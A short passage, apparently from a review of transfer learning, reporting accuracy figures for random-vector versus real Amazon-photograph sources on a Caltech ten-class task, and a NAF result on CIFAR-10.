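Yao, Song and colleagues also compared random vectors with real Amazon photographs as the source. The target was Caltech photographs of ten kinds of object, with four labelled images per class. Accuracy was 83.5% without a source, 88.1% to 89.9% with random vectors and 90.1% to 92.2% with the Amazon photographs, depending on the number of source examples. For the same number of examples, accuracy was 0.4 to 4.1 points higher with the real photographs. In this fairly easy task, replacing a badly mislabelled source with random vectors could therefore give accuracy only a few points below that of a clean source.

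Even the random source can become nearly redundant when a method makes better use of the unlabelled target images. On CIFAR-10, adding NAF to UDA, a method that learns from labelled and unlabelled images together, raised accuracy by 20.8 points after 20 epochs. Adding it to DST, a stronger method of the same kind, raised accuracy only from 85.47% to 85.53%.
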